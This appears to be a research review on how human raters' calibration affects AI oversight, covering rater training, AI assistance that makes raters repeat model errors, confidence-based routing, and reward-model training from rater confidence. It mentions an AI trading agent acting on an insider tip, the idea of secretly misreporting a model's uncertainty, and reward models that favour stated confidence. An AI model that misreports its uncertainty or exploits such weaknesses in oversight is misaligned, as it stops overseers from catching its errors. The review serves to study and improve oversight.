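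The improvement could have come from giving less extreme probabilities on every cell or from learning which cells to doubt. The researchers used an idea from the statistician David Blackwell to tell these explanations apart. Raters B and C from the first section are both perfectly calibrated, but C always says 70% and B says either 90% or 50%. B's probabilities have the same 70% average as C's but are more spread out, which statisticians call a mean-preserving spread. Blackwell showed that anyone making a decision does at least as well with B's probabilities as with C's, however much each kind of error matters. Comparing resolution can't guarantee this, because two sets of judgments with equal resolution may be useful for different decisions.

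The researchers first used a formula to correct each person's probabilities, separately for the judgments before and after exposure to the AI. If someone had only become more cautious about every cell, the correction would undo the change, leaving the corrected probabilities no more spread out than before. If the person had instead learned which cells were difficult, the corrected probabilities would spread out more while their average stayed the same.

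The spread increased very slightly in all three groups, and no more in the groups that had seen probabilities than in the group that had seen only verdicts, which did not show which cells were uncertain. The small increase probably reflects the general gain in accuracy. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they judged the result from graphs without a statistical test. The planned analyses also found no difference between the groups in how much accuracy or resolution improved.

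Participants had therefore copied the AI's general level of caution. The training moved the slope just over a third of the way from 0.29 to 1. Afterward, when participants said they were 90% sure, they still had only about a 77% chance of being right. The developer could have corrected most of the remaining error by fitting a formula to the first 100 judgments, for which it already had the right answers.

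Cautious displays might also harm raters who are already underconfident, as the commercial course did on true-or-false questions. A developer that used such displays for training would have to keep them separate from the AI's real confidence, and the researchers warn against secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. The experiment used one visual task and took about an hour, so it does not show whether the benefit lasts or carries over to other tasks.

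### Changing tasks and scarce feedback

Overseers of AI need training that still helps when the task changes, but the evidence that training can do this is weak. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's subjects improved on some other tasks but not all, and a course that helped analysts estimate ranges made them worse on true-or-false questions about the same subject. A rater who learns to be cautious on hard coding questions could become underconfident when the next batch is easier.

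People can learn quickly when they get immediate feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI system's answers were right from its stated confidence alone, and told them the result each time. When the system was overconfident, their accuracy over 50 trials rose from 55% in the first ten to 87% in the last ten. But when the system was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern. The confidence signal was also unusually clear, since an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time. Participants were learning to interpret a machine's confidence, which is easier to observe than their own errors.

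Raters of AI outputs would get such feedback much more slowly. If one item in ten is a gold item, a rater has to judge 500 items to get feedback on 50. Revealing the answers also uses up the gold items faster. Nobody can give this feedback on questions that experts can't settle.

Even an honest and careful rater cannot count on being well calibrated without feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that people who don't learn the outcomes can expect good calibration on a set of similar questions only if they regard the questions as independent. Suppose a rater checks 100 answers that are all right if a software manual is up to date and all wrong if it isn't. A rater who thinks there is a 70% chance that the manual is up to date should say 70% for each answer, but the share of right answers will be either 100% or 0%. With feedback, the rater would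 find out which after the first few answers. Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

### The cost of training

Suppose a developer needs 200 raters and each gold item takes 30 seconds, so 100 items take 50 minutes. The table gives the raters' time for several approaches, but not the cost of preparing gold items and training materials.

| Approach | Hours of raters' time |
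|---|---|
| Correct 200 raters with a formula, using 100 gold items each | 167 |
| Give 200 raters an hour of training, then test each on 100 gold items | 367 |
| Give 200 raters the ten-session programme of Carpenter and colleagues | 1,070 |
| Test 2,000 candidates on 100 gold items each and keep the best tenth | 1,670 |

A formula is the cheapest way to correct general overconfidence, and the developer can refit it when the work changes. The ten-session programme cost about $41 per worker at low pay rates, and 25 workers left before finishing. Selection takes the most time, but it can find people who already discriminate well between their right and wrong answers, a skill that training has not reliably produced. If the developer already tests candidates for accuracy, selection adds much less than the cost shown in the table.

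A short course still makes sense for raters who act on their own confidence, such as a reviewer who decides alone whether to override a model. A formula can correct the reviewer's stated probability afterwards, but by then the decision may already have taken effect. However, Kelly and Mandel, Stone and Opel, and Moore and colleagues measured only the probabilities people stated, and did not test whether training makes people check doubtful answers more carefully.

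Teaching raters about the subject is probably a better use of time than giving them more feedback on their confidence. A half-hour lecture on art history raised accuracy on hard slides by 14 points, and the equivalent for a code reviewer might be a lesson on the bugs that AI systems most often introduce. More skilled people also tend to be better at telling which of their answers are right, as McIntosh and colleagues found with pattern puzzles, but teaching someone a skill may not have the same effect. Because the art lecture also raised confidence, a developer should fit the correction formula after such lessons.

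## Raters who work with AI help

Many raters have an AI assistant that suggests answers, looks for flaws or finds evidence. A calibration score measured without this help may not hold with it, because help can change confidence and accuracy by different amounts. Suppose a well-calibrated rater is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence. If an assistant raises the rater's accuracy to 80% and confidence to 92%, the rater becomes 12 points overconfident. A formula for correcting stated confidence that was fitted on the unaided answers would leave the 92% unchanged.

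AI help can also make raters repeat the model's mistakes. If a model is right on 80% of two-choice items, a rater is right on 75%, and they err independently, an answer they agree on is right 92% of the time. If the rater copies the model, that figure is still 80%.

### Higher scores and poorer self-assessment

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logical problems from the American Law School Admission Test. According to Koch, participants scored about 3 points above the norm for the test but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Accurate self-assessment earned extra pay, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, so participants had a reason to estimate carefully.

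Everyone in this first study used AI, so it alone does not show that AI caused the overestimate. The crowdworkers whom Jansen and colleagues tested without AI overestimated their scores on 20 logic questions by only 1.4 points, but the questions and the people were different.

AI does not always make people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average they underestimated themselves, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group that had AI and no other intervention. The study also used AUROC to measure how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. It averaged 0.75 in the first group and 0.70 in the second. Neither measure differed significantly across the study's five conditions. But AUROC could be calculated only for the 401 people who had both right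 and wrong answers, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in it.

Koch describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer AI explanations made 301 participants more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence that follows the AI's

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's confidence in their own judgments moves towards an AI system's. They asked 270 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. The workers answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI system and 40 more alone. In the middle stage, they gave their own answer and confidence on each question before they saw the AI's. The AI was right on 80% of those questions and its average confidence was 80.4%, while the workers' own answers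 were right about 64% of the time throughout.

The workers' average confidence moved closer to the AI's in the middle stage and stayed closer after the AI was gone. Because they rated each question before seeing the AI's answer, they picked up its general level of confidence rather than its doubts about particular questions. This made calibration worse for most of them, because 201 of the 270 were overconfident in the middle stage but less confident than the AI, and moving towards it took them further from their own accuracy. The cautious AI in the blood cell experiment had made people less overconfident, perhaps because they imitated it in the same way.

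Confidence also became less useful for comparing workers. The correlation between workers' average confidence and their accuracy was already weak at the start, at 0.17, and fell to 0.06 with the AI and 0.03 afterwards. This correlation does not measure whether each worker could still tell their own right answers from their wrong ones.

No group worked through all three stages without AI, so practice may explain part of the change in confidence. But some workers who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general rise in confidence would not explain. Telling workers after each question whether they were right weakened the drift toward the AI's confidence, and in the last stage the confidence of workers who got this feedback was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

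Raters' confidence follows the AI's even more closely after they see its advice. Among workers who could revise their answers, average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points before they saw the advice and by 3.0 points afterwards. If a developer collects only the final confidence, it may therefore reflect the AI more than the rater.

People gain more from AI advice when the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. When correct advice came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When the confidence levels were reversed, it rose by only 2 points. The researchers describe this as a difference in calibration, but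 "high" and "low" do not stand for specific probabilities, so the experiment mainly tested discrimination. The two conditions also used different puzzles, which may explain some of the difference.

### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

Checking an AI system's answer can make people more confident in it even when it is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, read an answer from an early version of GPT-4, and estimated the probabilities again. They then researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a final judgment. They knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 36 of the questions.

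Participants became more confident in the model's answer after reading it, and still more confident after their research. This happened even on the 12 questions that the model got wrong, though their confidence rose less on those. When they found no contrary evidence, many took that as support for the model. One wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

The rise after reading the answer is reasonable, because someone who has no idea should assign about a 75% probability to the answer of a model that is right 75% of the time. The rise after research is more worrying. People who weigh informative evidence correctly will sometimes become surer of a wrong answer, but on average their log-odds for wrong answers should fall. But there were only 12 wrong answers, all on specialized subjects, and a few misleading sources could have affected the average. The experiment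 also had no group that did the research without seeing the model's answer, so it does not prove that confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) caused the rise.

Half the participants also received questions from the model to guide their research. The questions did not improve their accuracy, which was 73%, compared with 74% for the other participants and 75% for the model alone. When the model's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its guiding questions were likely to lead a non-expert to the truth.

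Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. People who know the limits of their knowledge can do well this way, but they don't check the model on the questions they know least about.

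### Raters who repeat the model's errors

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-relevant items. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether an AI system's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. For each item, they took the most common answer from each of three groups of three raters. One group worked without help, and the other two had different kinds of AI help.

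Without help, the raters were right on 62.5% of items. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two main models in the study, was right on 65.3%. They often made different mistakes:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Raters wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who could always choose the right answer when either the raters or Sonnet had it would be right on 78.0% of items. That figure overstates what is achievable, because it includes lucky guesses. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by flipping separate coins, each is right half the time and at least one is right 75% of the time, but there is no way to tell which one to believe. The researchers also chose datasets on which a test model was right less than 70% of the time, so there were more model errors to correct than there would be in easier work.

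Raters still complemented Sonnet better than a second model did. On the items set aside for testing, someone who always knew which of the two answers to trust would be right 74.9% of the time with Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and 79.1% of the time with Sonnet and the raters. The raters were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but their errors overlapped less with Sonnet's.

The first kind of help came from Sonnet, which gave three possible answers in random order with a short reason for each. The second came from Gemini, which split the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table compares raters with and without help, and the model errors in it are those of the model that provided the help.

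| | Three possible answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed with AI help, but raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors. They were right where Sonnet was wrong on about 7% of items with Sonnet's help, compared with 12.7% without it. Picking the right answer whenever either the rater or Sonnet had it would therefore give about 72% accuracy with help, instead of 78.0% without it.

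The list of possible answers often included the right one, but raters seldom chose it when Sonnet favoured another. Of the raters who picked a listed answer in these cases, only 11% chose the right one on the deception tasks and 16% on the tasks about users' preferences, yet the list did not show which answer Sonnet favoured. On detailed plans that the robot should have refused, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

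These comparisons do not prove that help caused the drop, because the researchers recruited for each condition separately and could not establish that they had assigned raters at random. But the drop was large with both kinds of help, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when raters saw an AI system's verdict and reasoning.

### Choosing between human and model by confidence

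A developer could try to get the best of both by routing, which means using the rater's answer on some items and the model's on others. Shi and colleagues tested three rules based on confidence:

- Use whichever answer has the higher confidence.
- Use the rater's answer when the model's confidence is below a cut-off.
- Predict from both confidences how likely each answer is to be right, and use the likelier one.

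They tried these rules in 260 configurations, which varied the dataset, the measure of confidence, the way of correcting it, and the pairing of raters and models. Even with the best rule for each configuration, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the raters alone or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

That comparison is demanding because a developer may not know in advance whether raters or the model will do better on a given task. Across all the test items, the best rule for combining unaided raters' answers with Sonnet's was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The gain was small next to the 79.1% that a perfect choice between them would achieve. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result with more than 420 participants. Routing items between humans and the AI by corrected confidence added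 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy, and humans were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items.

Routing works only if confidence varies in a way that shows which answer is more likely to be wrong, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. If the raters in Shi and colleagues' study had stated 62.5% confidence on every item and Sonnet 65.3%, both would have been perfectly calibrated overall. But a rule that picked the answer with the higher confidence would have chosen Sonnet's every time and corrected none of its errors.

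AUROC measures how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from errors, with 0.5 being chance. It was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. The raters' figure was 0.64, but it was based on how much the three raters agreed, so it does not show how well each rater's own stated confidence identified errors.

Rescaling the models' confidence reduced their expected calibration error (ECE) to between 0.04 and 0.09 when the researchers pooled the datasets, but ECE stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 within single datasets. Pooling can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model always states 65% confidence and is right on 80% of one task and 50% of another. If the tasks are equally common, its pooled ECE is zero, but its ECE on each task is 0.15. Small samples also inflate ECE, which may account for part of the error within datasets. Rescaling with a formula that keeps answers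 in the same order of confidence cannot improve the AUROC.

Confident errors are particularly hard to catch this way. On unsafe robot tasks, one rule kept 39 wrong answers from Sonnet that the raters would have corrected, because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts. With Gemini, the rule that predicted how likely each answer was to be right chose Gemini's answer on every item.

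AI help can mislead raters on cases where routing to them would otherwise have corrected the AI's error. In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after an insider tip and mentioned the tip in its report to a manager. All three unaided raters correctly said that the report was not deceptive. All three raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions said that it was, though they were less confident than the unaided raters. Sonnet was also wrong but not very confident, so a rule with a confidence cut-off would have used the raters' answer. This would have corrected the error only if the raters had worked without help.

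### Where routing worked better

Jain and colleagues had more success with fact-checking. Their AI system and human raters checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI searched the web and gave a verdict up to 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict. The researchers used the raters' majority verdict for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, and the AI's verdict for the rest.

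| | AI confidence of 62% or less | Higher AI confidence | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 60.5% | 92% | 87.7% |
| Raters' majority right | 71.3% | 82% | 80.6% |
| Routing between them | 71.3% | 92% | 89.3% |

Routing worked because the sentences on which the AI had low confidence were much harder for the AI but only somewhat harder for people. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. A range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on that exact choice. Raters stated their confidence on a four-point scale, but Jain and colleagues did not analyse it. Their result therefore supports measuring the AI's confidence but is little evidence about selecting calibrated raters.

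Shi and colleagues' results suggest that factual questions suit routing. On their questions that required searching for facts, combining Sonnet with unaided raters raised accuracy from 81.2% to as much as 86.2%. But Gemini alone was right on 89.2% of these questions, and the best result with raters was only 89.6%.

Jain and colleagues also compared nine kinds of AI help on the sentences where the AI's confidence was low. Only one significantly improved individual raters' accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. It showed search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. This evidence made raters more accurate when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and no less accurate when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with reasoning helped more when the AI was right but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy did not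 prevent this drop.

When a larger group of raters worked with the evidence, routing was right on 91.3% of all sentences. People from the earlier experiments could take part again, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Help was also less useful in a later round. Individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Evidence no longer improved raters' accuracy on the sentences with low AI confidence, and help that included the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

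### Measuring raters who have help

A developer should measure raters' calibration under their working conditions, with the same assistant and display. If raters will see a model's verdict on the job, a test without it measures a different skill. The developer should repeat the test when the assistant changes or raters become more experienced, and fit separate correction formulas for judgments made with and without help.

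The test should report accuracy separately for items the model gets right and items it gets wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and two raters are also right 80% of the time with its help. One copies every answer and so corrects no errors. The other is right on 85% of the items the model gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy is the same, but only the second rater is useful for finding the model's mistakes.

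Measuring how often a rater catches the model's errors takes many gold items, especially when the model is accurate. If the model is right 90% of the time, 100 random gold items contain only about ten of its errors. For a rater who catches half of them, the standard error of the catch rate is about 16 percentage points. The developer could add more items that the model gets wrong, but would then need to reweight the results to match the model's error rate in real work before measuring overall calibration. Too many model errors could also make raters more suspicious during the test than they are on the job.

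Raters should give an answer and a probability before they see any AI help, just as they should before seeing another person's view. Comparing these with a second judgment made after seeing the help shows how often it corrects a mistake, how often it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and whether confidence rises more than accuracy. The developer can use the first judgment for routing or combining verdicts when independence matters most, and the second when help has proved useful.

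Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for a judgment before showing them the AI's advice, but they did not test whether this preserves more corrections. The drift in Li and colleagues' experiment shows that even a first judgment is not fully independent of the assistant. A developer can reduce that drift by telling raters how they did on gold items, and can check for it by having them do some batches without AI. Collecting two judgments per item takes more time than collecting one, but it may be enough to do this for a random sample of items.

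## What rater calibration does to a reward model

Most reward models learn only from which answer each rater chose, so their quality depends on how often raters choose the better answer, and overconfidence does no direct harm. Calibration becomes important when a developer also uses the raters' confidence in training, for example as a label, margin, weight or filter.

### Learning from plain choices

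The logistic curve in the standard design comes from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a positive strength, and the chance that a person prefers the first answer is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If an answer with reward r has strength e^r, then

P(first preferred) = e^r₁/(e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

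where σ is the logistic function. The reward gap, r₁ − r₂, is therefore the log-odds of the preference. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, 0.85 means 70%, 1.39 means 80% and 4.6 means 99%.

Training lowers the average of a loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer is ahead by 2, 0.69 if the two are level, and 2.13 if the chosen answer is behind by 2. The formula does not include the rater's confidence.

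Accuracy does affect the result. Suppose that raters see many similar pairs in which the first answer is better, and that they choose it in a share q of cases. With a reward gap of d, the average loss is

−q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln(1 − σ(d))

which is smallest when σ(d) = q, or d = ln(q/(1 − q)). Raters who are right 80% of the time produce a gap of 1.39, and raters who are right 70% of the time produce a gap of 0.85, whatever confidence they state. Rater A, who always claims 99% certainty but is right 80% of the time, is therefore more useful here than the perfectly calibrated Rater C, who is right 70% of the time.

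Random errors shrink the gap but do not reverse it, as long as raters are right more than half the time. Shared mistakes can reverse it: if raters choose the better answer in only 30% of a certain kind of pair, the gap becomes −0.85 and the reward model scores the worse answer higher.

The calculation assumes that the reward model learns from many similar pairs. If it memorizes a pair that only one rater has judged, it can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the two responses' scores, because no second rating limits that gap. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reports that it trained its reward models on each comparison only once, because longer training could cause this kind of overfitting.

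### Confidence as a soft label

A soft label replaces the plain choice with a probability p that the first answer is better. The loss becomes

−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

This has the same form as before, with the stated probability p replacing the share of choices. The best gap is now ln(p/(1 − p)), so an overconfident p directly changes what the reward model learns.

Suppose one rater says there is a 99% chance that the first of two answers is better, but is right only 70% of the time when that confident. A second, well-calibrated rater puts the chance at 30%. If both labels go into training, the loss is smallest when the reward model predicts their average, 64.5%.

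| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's label | 99% | 70% |
| Reward gap from that label alone | 4.60 | 0.85 |
| Average with the second rater's 30% | 64.5% | 50% |
| Reward gap from the average | 0.60 | 0 |

The two judgments are equally strong evidence for opposite answers, so they should cancel out, and after correction they do. Before correction, the first answer gets a higher reward only because one rater exaggerates.

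Overconfidence can do only limited damage, because a plain choice is already the same as a soft label of 100%. If Rater A labels many similar pairs, the average label for the better answer is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 1%, or 79.4%, which gives a gap of 1.35, compared with 1.39 for plain choices. If all raters are as overconfident as A, soft labels are almost the same as plain ones, and the developer gains nothing by asking for confidence.

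Correcting A's labels to 80% would lower the average to 68% and the gap to 0.75. Applying the same correction to every rater here would shrink all the gaps but leave the answers in the same order. Correction is more useful when some raters are more overconfident than others, or when a rater's confidence varies. Rater B, for example, judges half the items with 90% accuracy and guesses on the rest. With plain choices, B's guesses count as much as B's informed judgements, whereas soft labels record each guess as 50%, which favours neither answer.

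Soft labels often come from several people's votes instead of one person's stated confidence. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for instance, uses four public datasets with several annotations per comparison. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes work that treats collected preference probabilities as the true distribution, so any miscalibration in them carries over into the reward model.

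Developers who have only verbal ratings must first turn them into numbers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticizes assigning arbitrary values, such as 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, to four levels of preference. It recommends ordinal regression, which estimates the values from the data. Where questions have right answers, developers could instead set the values by recalibrating on gold items.

### Margins, weights and filters

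Meta asked its annotators to choose between two answers and say whether their choice was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/ unsure". This scale mainly measures how much better an answer is, which is different from confidence, since a rater can be 99% sure that one answer is slightly better. The lowest level mixes the two because it covers both a rater who is sure that the difference is tiny and one who has no idea which answer is better.

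The ratings did contain useful information. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness comparisons they rated "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those they put in the lowest category. Annotators also agreed with one another more often when the difference between the two responses was large.

For Llama 2, Meta used the ratings to set a margin, m, which was larger for stronger preferences:

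loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

With a margin m, the chosen answer's reward must be ahead by m before the loss falls to the level a tie would have without the margin. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which a rater scores one answer 5 and the other 2, for a margin of 3. If raters who are right 80% of the time express a preference this strong on every pair, the reward gap that minimizes the loss rises from 1.39 to about 4.1. Without the margin, a gap that large would mean that the raters were right 98% of the time.

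*Llama 2* reports that the margin improved accuracy on pairs with a clear difference but also pushed reward scores towards two extremes, more so when the margin was larger. Meta suggested more work on calibrating rewards, since later training can be sensitive to such shifts. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Most developers still reduce ratings to plain choices.

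Another method multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), this raised a reward model's score on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing reward models, from 91.5 to 92.7. It also did better than adding a margin to the loss. But it gives more influence to raters who habitually use the top of the scale. If one rater always states a preference with weight 3 and another always disagrees with weight 1, the reward gap settles at 1.10, the same as if three out of four equally weighted raters had preferred the first rater's choice.

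A developer can also discard comparisons that raters were unsure about. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) tested this with small AI models as annotators. In one pair of models, the larger model averaged 70.0 on a measure called gold reward accuracy when it learned from the 30% of the small model's labels with the highest confidence. It averaged 66.7 with all the small model's labels and 65.7 with human labels. This shows that the small model's confidence was informative, but a human rater's may not be.

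Filtering one rater's answers by confidence works as long as the rater is more confident when right than when wrong. Using a single cut-off for all raters also requires them to use the confidence scale in the same way. A cut-off of 85% would keep all of Rater A's choices, the half of B's that are right 90% of the time, and none of C's. If A's confidence were corrected to 80%, the same cut-off would remove all of A's choices, even though they are good enough to be useful. Filtering can also remove most of the hard comparisons, so the reward model learns mainly from easy ones.

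### Estimating reliability during training

Instead of using stated confidence, a developer can include each rater's reliability in the Bradley-Terry model:

P(first preferred) = σ(β × (r₁ − r₂))

The factor β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0, the rater chooses at random, and as β grows, the rater chooses the answer with the higher reward more consistently. When the two rewards differ by 1.39, a rater is right 67% of the time if β is 0.5, 80% if it is 1 and 94% if it is 2. β is therefore closer to a measure of accuracy than of calibration.

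*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusted the Bradley-Terry model to account for how closely an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. In a setting where feedback was likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

Reliability can also vary from one comparison to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used an AI judge to estimate whether a choice reflected a cognitive bias, such as ignoring how rare something is, and lowered β for choices that probably did. In their larger experiment, which used a dataset of about 30,000 test cases, simulated raters chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The model gave the correct answer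 42.4% of the time before training, less than 2% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β.

The improvement depended on how accurately the AI judge detected each bias. The method improved results by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four where its accuracy was below 55%. The researchers had also used correct answers to set the method's parameters and to reverse the judge's direction on biases that it tended to get backwards. Because the biased choices were simulated, the experiment does not show how well the method would work on real raters, whose mistakes may be harder to recognize.

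Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the reliability of each rater while training the AI system. Like the Dawid-Skene method, RE-PO infers who is reliable without gold items, but it also uses the model's own current judgment. Let p be the probability that the model currently gives to the rater's choice and η the rater's estimated reliability. The probability that the choice is correct is then

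w = pη/(pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

The method trains the model with w as a soft label, sets each rater's reliability to the average w of their choices, and repeats both steps. Suppose the model gives a rater's choice a 20% chance of being correct. If the rater's estimated reliability is 90%, w is 69% and the label still favours the rater's choice. If the estimated reliability is 60%, w is 27% and the label favours the answer that the rater rejected.

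At the start of training, p is close to 50%, so w is close to η. A rater with a reliability of 80% would therefore get a soft label of about 80%, which is also the correct value for Rater A's stated 99%. For a rater whose confidence never varies, RE-PO can produce much the same label as recalibration without needing gold items or stated probabilities. However, it gives Rater B a single reliability, so it does not use B's knowledge of which answers are guesses.

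Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, a dataset of choices from 227 human annotators. They added it to DPO, which trains an AI system on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding RE-PO raised the share of the trained system's answers that an AI judge preferred to reference answers from 39.3% to 44.4% for a Llama 3 model and from 26.4% to 28.8% for a Mistral model.

In the main experiments, RE-PO raised scores by up to 7 percentage points. The data did not identify individual annotators, so the method treated all labels as coming from one person, and the gains cannot have come from telling good raters from bad ones. The gains also depended on the starting value for reliability. One model scored 35.5% on a length-adjusted version of the test when that value was 90%, compared with about 31% for the other starting values and 28.5% without RE-PO. The researchers used the value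 that did best on this same test, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

Cao and colleagues prove that an idealized version of RE-PO finds each annotator's true reliability if the model is perfectly calibrated. In a test with artificial errors, its estimates closely tracked the true values. But they warn that if the model starts out badly misaligned, RE-PO could treat incorrect labels as reliable.

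### Correcting how raters use a scale

People also use rating scales differently. One person may give most answers between 70 and 90 out of 100, while another spreads the same answers between 20 and 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after training a reward model. For each rater, the method fits a straight line that converts the model's reward into that person's ratings:

rating = slope × reward + offset

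It then shrinks each person's slope and offset towards the group average, with the same formula that developers can use for estimates of overconfidence.

Raj tested PEBS on ratings by 1,394 participants in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with AI systems. Using one line for everyone gave a typical error of 25.5 points on the 100-point scale when predicting new ratings. PEBS reduced that error by 8.58%, to 23.3 points, while fitting each person's line without shrinking it reduced it by 7.02%.

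This kind of calibration is different from matching confidence to correctness. PRISM's ratings are opinions about answers, and PEBS does not check whether those opinions are right. A rater who gives high scores to everything is generous, but not necessarily overconfident. Correcting the offset alone reduced the error by 7.46%, so most of the benefit came from adjusting for each rater's generosity.

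PEBS also does not help a reward model pick the better of two answers. For any one rater, a line with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order, and the model correctly predicted 68.3% of participants' choices both with and without the correction. The correction does change the size of the reward gaps, which can matter in later training.

The results give some support for shrinking individual corrections when data are limited. PEBS beat a single line for everyone once it had five ratings per person, while individual lines without shrinkage needed about 20 to do as well as the single line. But PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of participants. In a separate test on ratings of coherence, it also increased the error considerably with two of four underlying AI models.

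### Answers that express confidence

A rater's confidence in a judgment is separate from the confidence an AI system expresses in its answer, so a well-calibrated rater may still prefer an assertive answer to a hesitant one. Leng, Huang and colleagues found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025) that reward models can favour stated confidence regardless of whether the answer is good.

The researchers added a line with a confidence score to the answers in RewardBench. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. In one test, they compared identical answers with different scores. In another, they gave the worse answer in each pair a high score and the better answer a low one. The table shows the results for ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu 2, a DPO model that can also score answers.

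| | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical good answers: high confidence scored higher | 97% | 60% |
| Identical bad answers: high confidence scored higher | 87% | 59% |
| Better answer scored higher, no confidence stated | 92% | 75% |
| Better answer scored higher, despite low confidence | 41% | 64% |

For ArmoRM, adding one line made the worse answer win most of the time. The experiment tested stated confidence scores, not assertive tone, which could have a larger or smaller effect. It also does not show that human raters caused the bias. Leng and colleagues note that training data for reward models seldom include explicit confidence scores, so the models probably did not learn the preference from raters who compared such scores. The preference might come from raters' taste for assertive writing or from earlier training text.

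Leng and colleagues corrected the bias without changing the raters. In one method, they trained the reward model further so that high stated confidence raised the score of a chosen answer and lowered the score of a rejected one. Compared with ordinary training, training an AI system with the corrected rewards lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on a set of school maths problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. This method still relies on raters to choose the right answers, because a wrong choice would train the reward model to score a bad answer higher when it is stated confidently.

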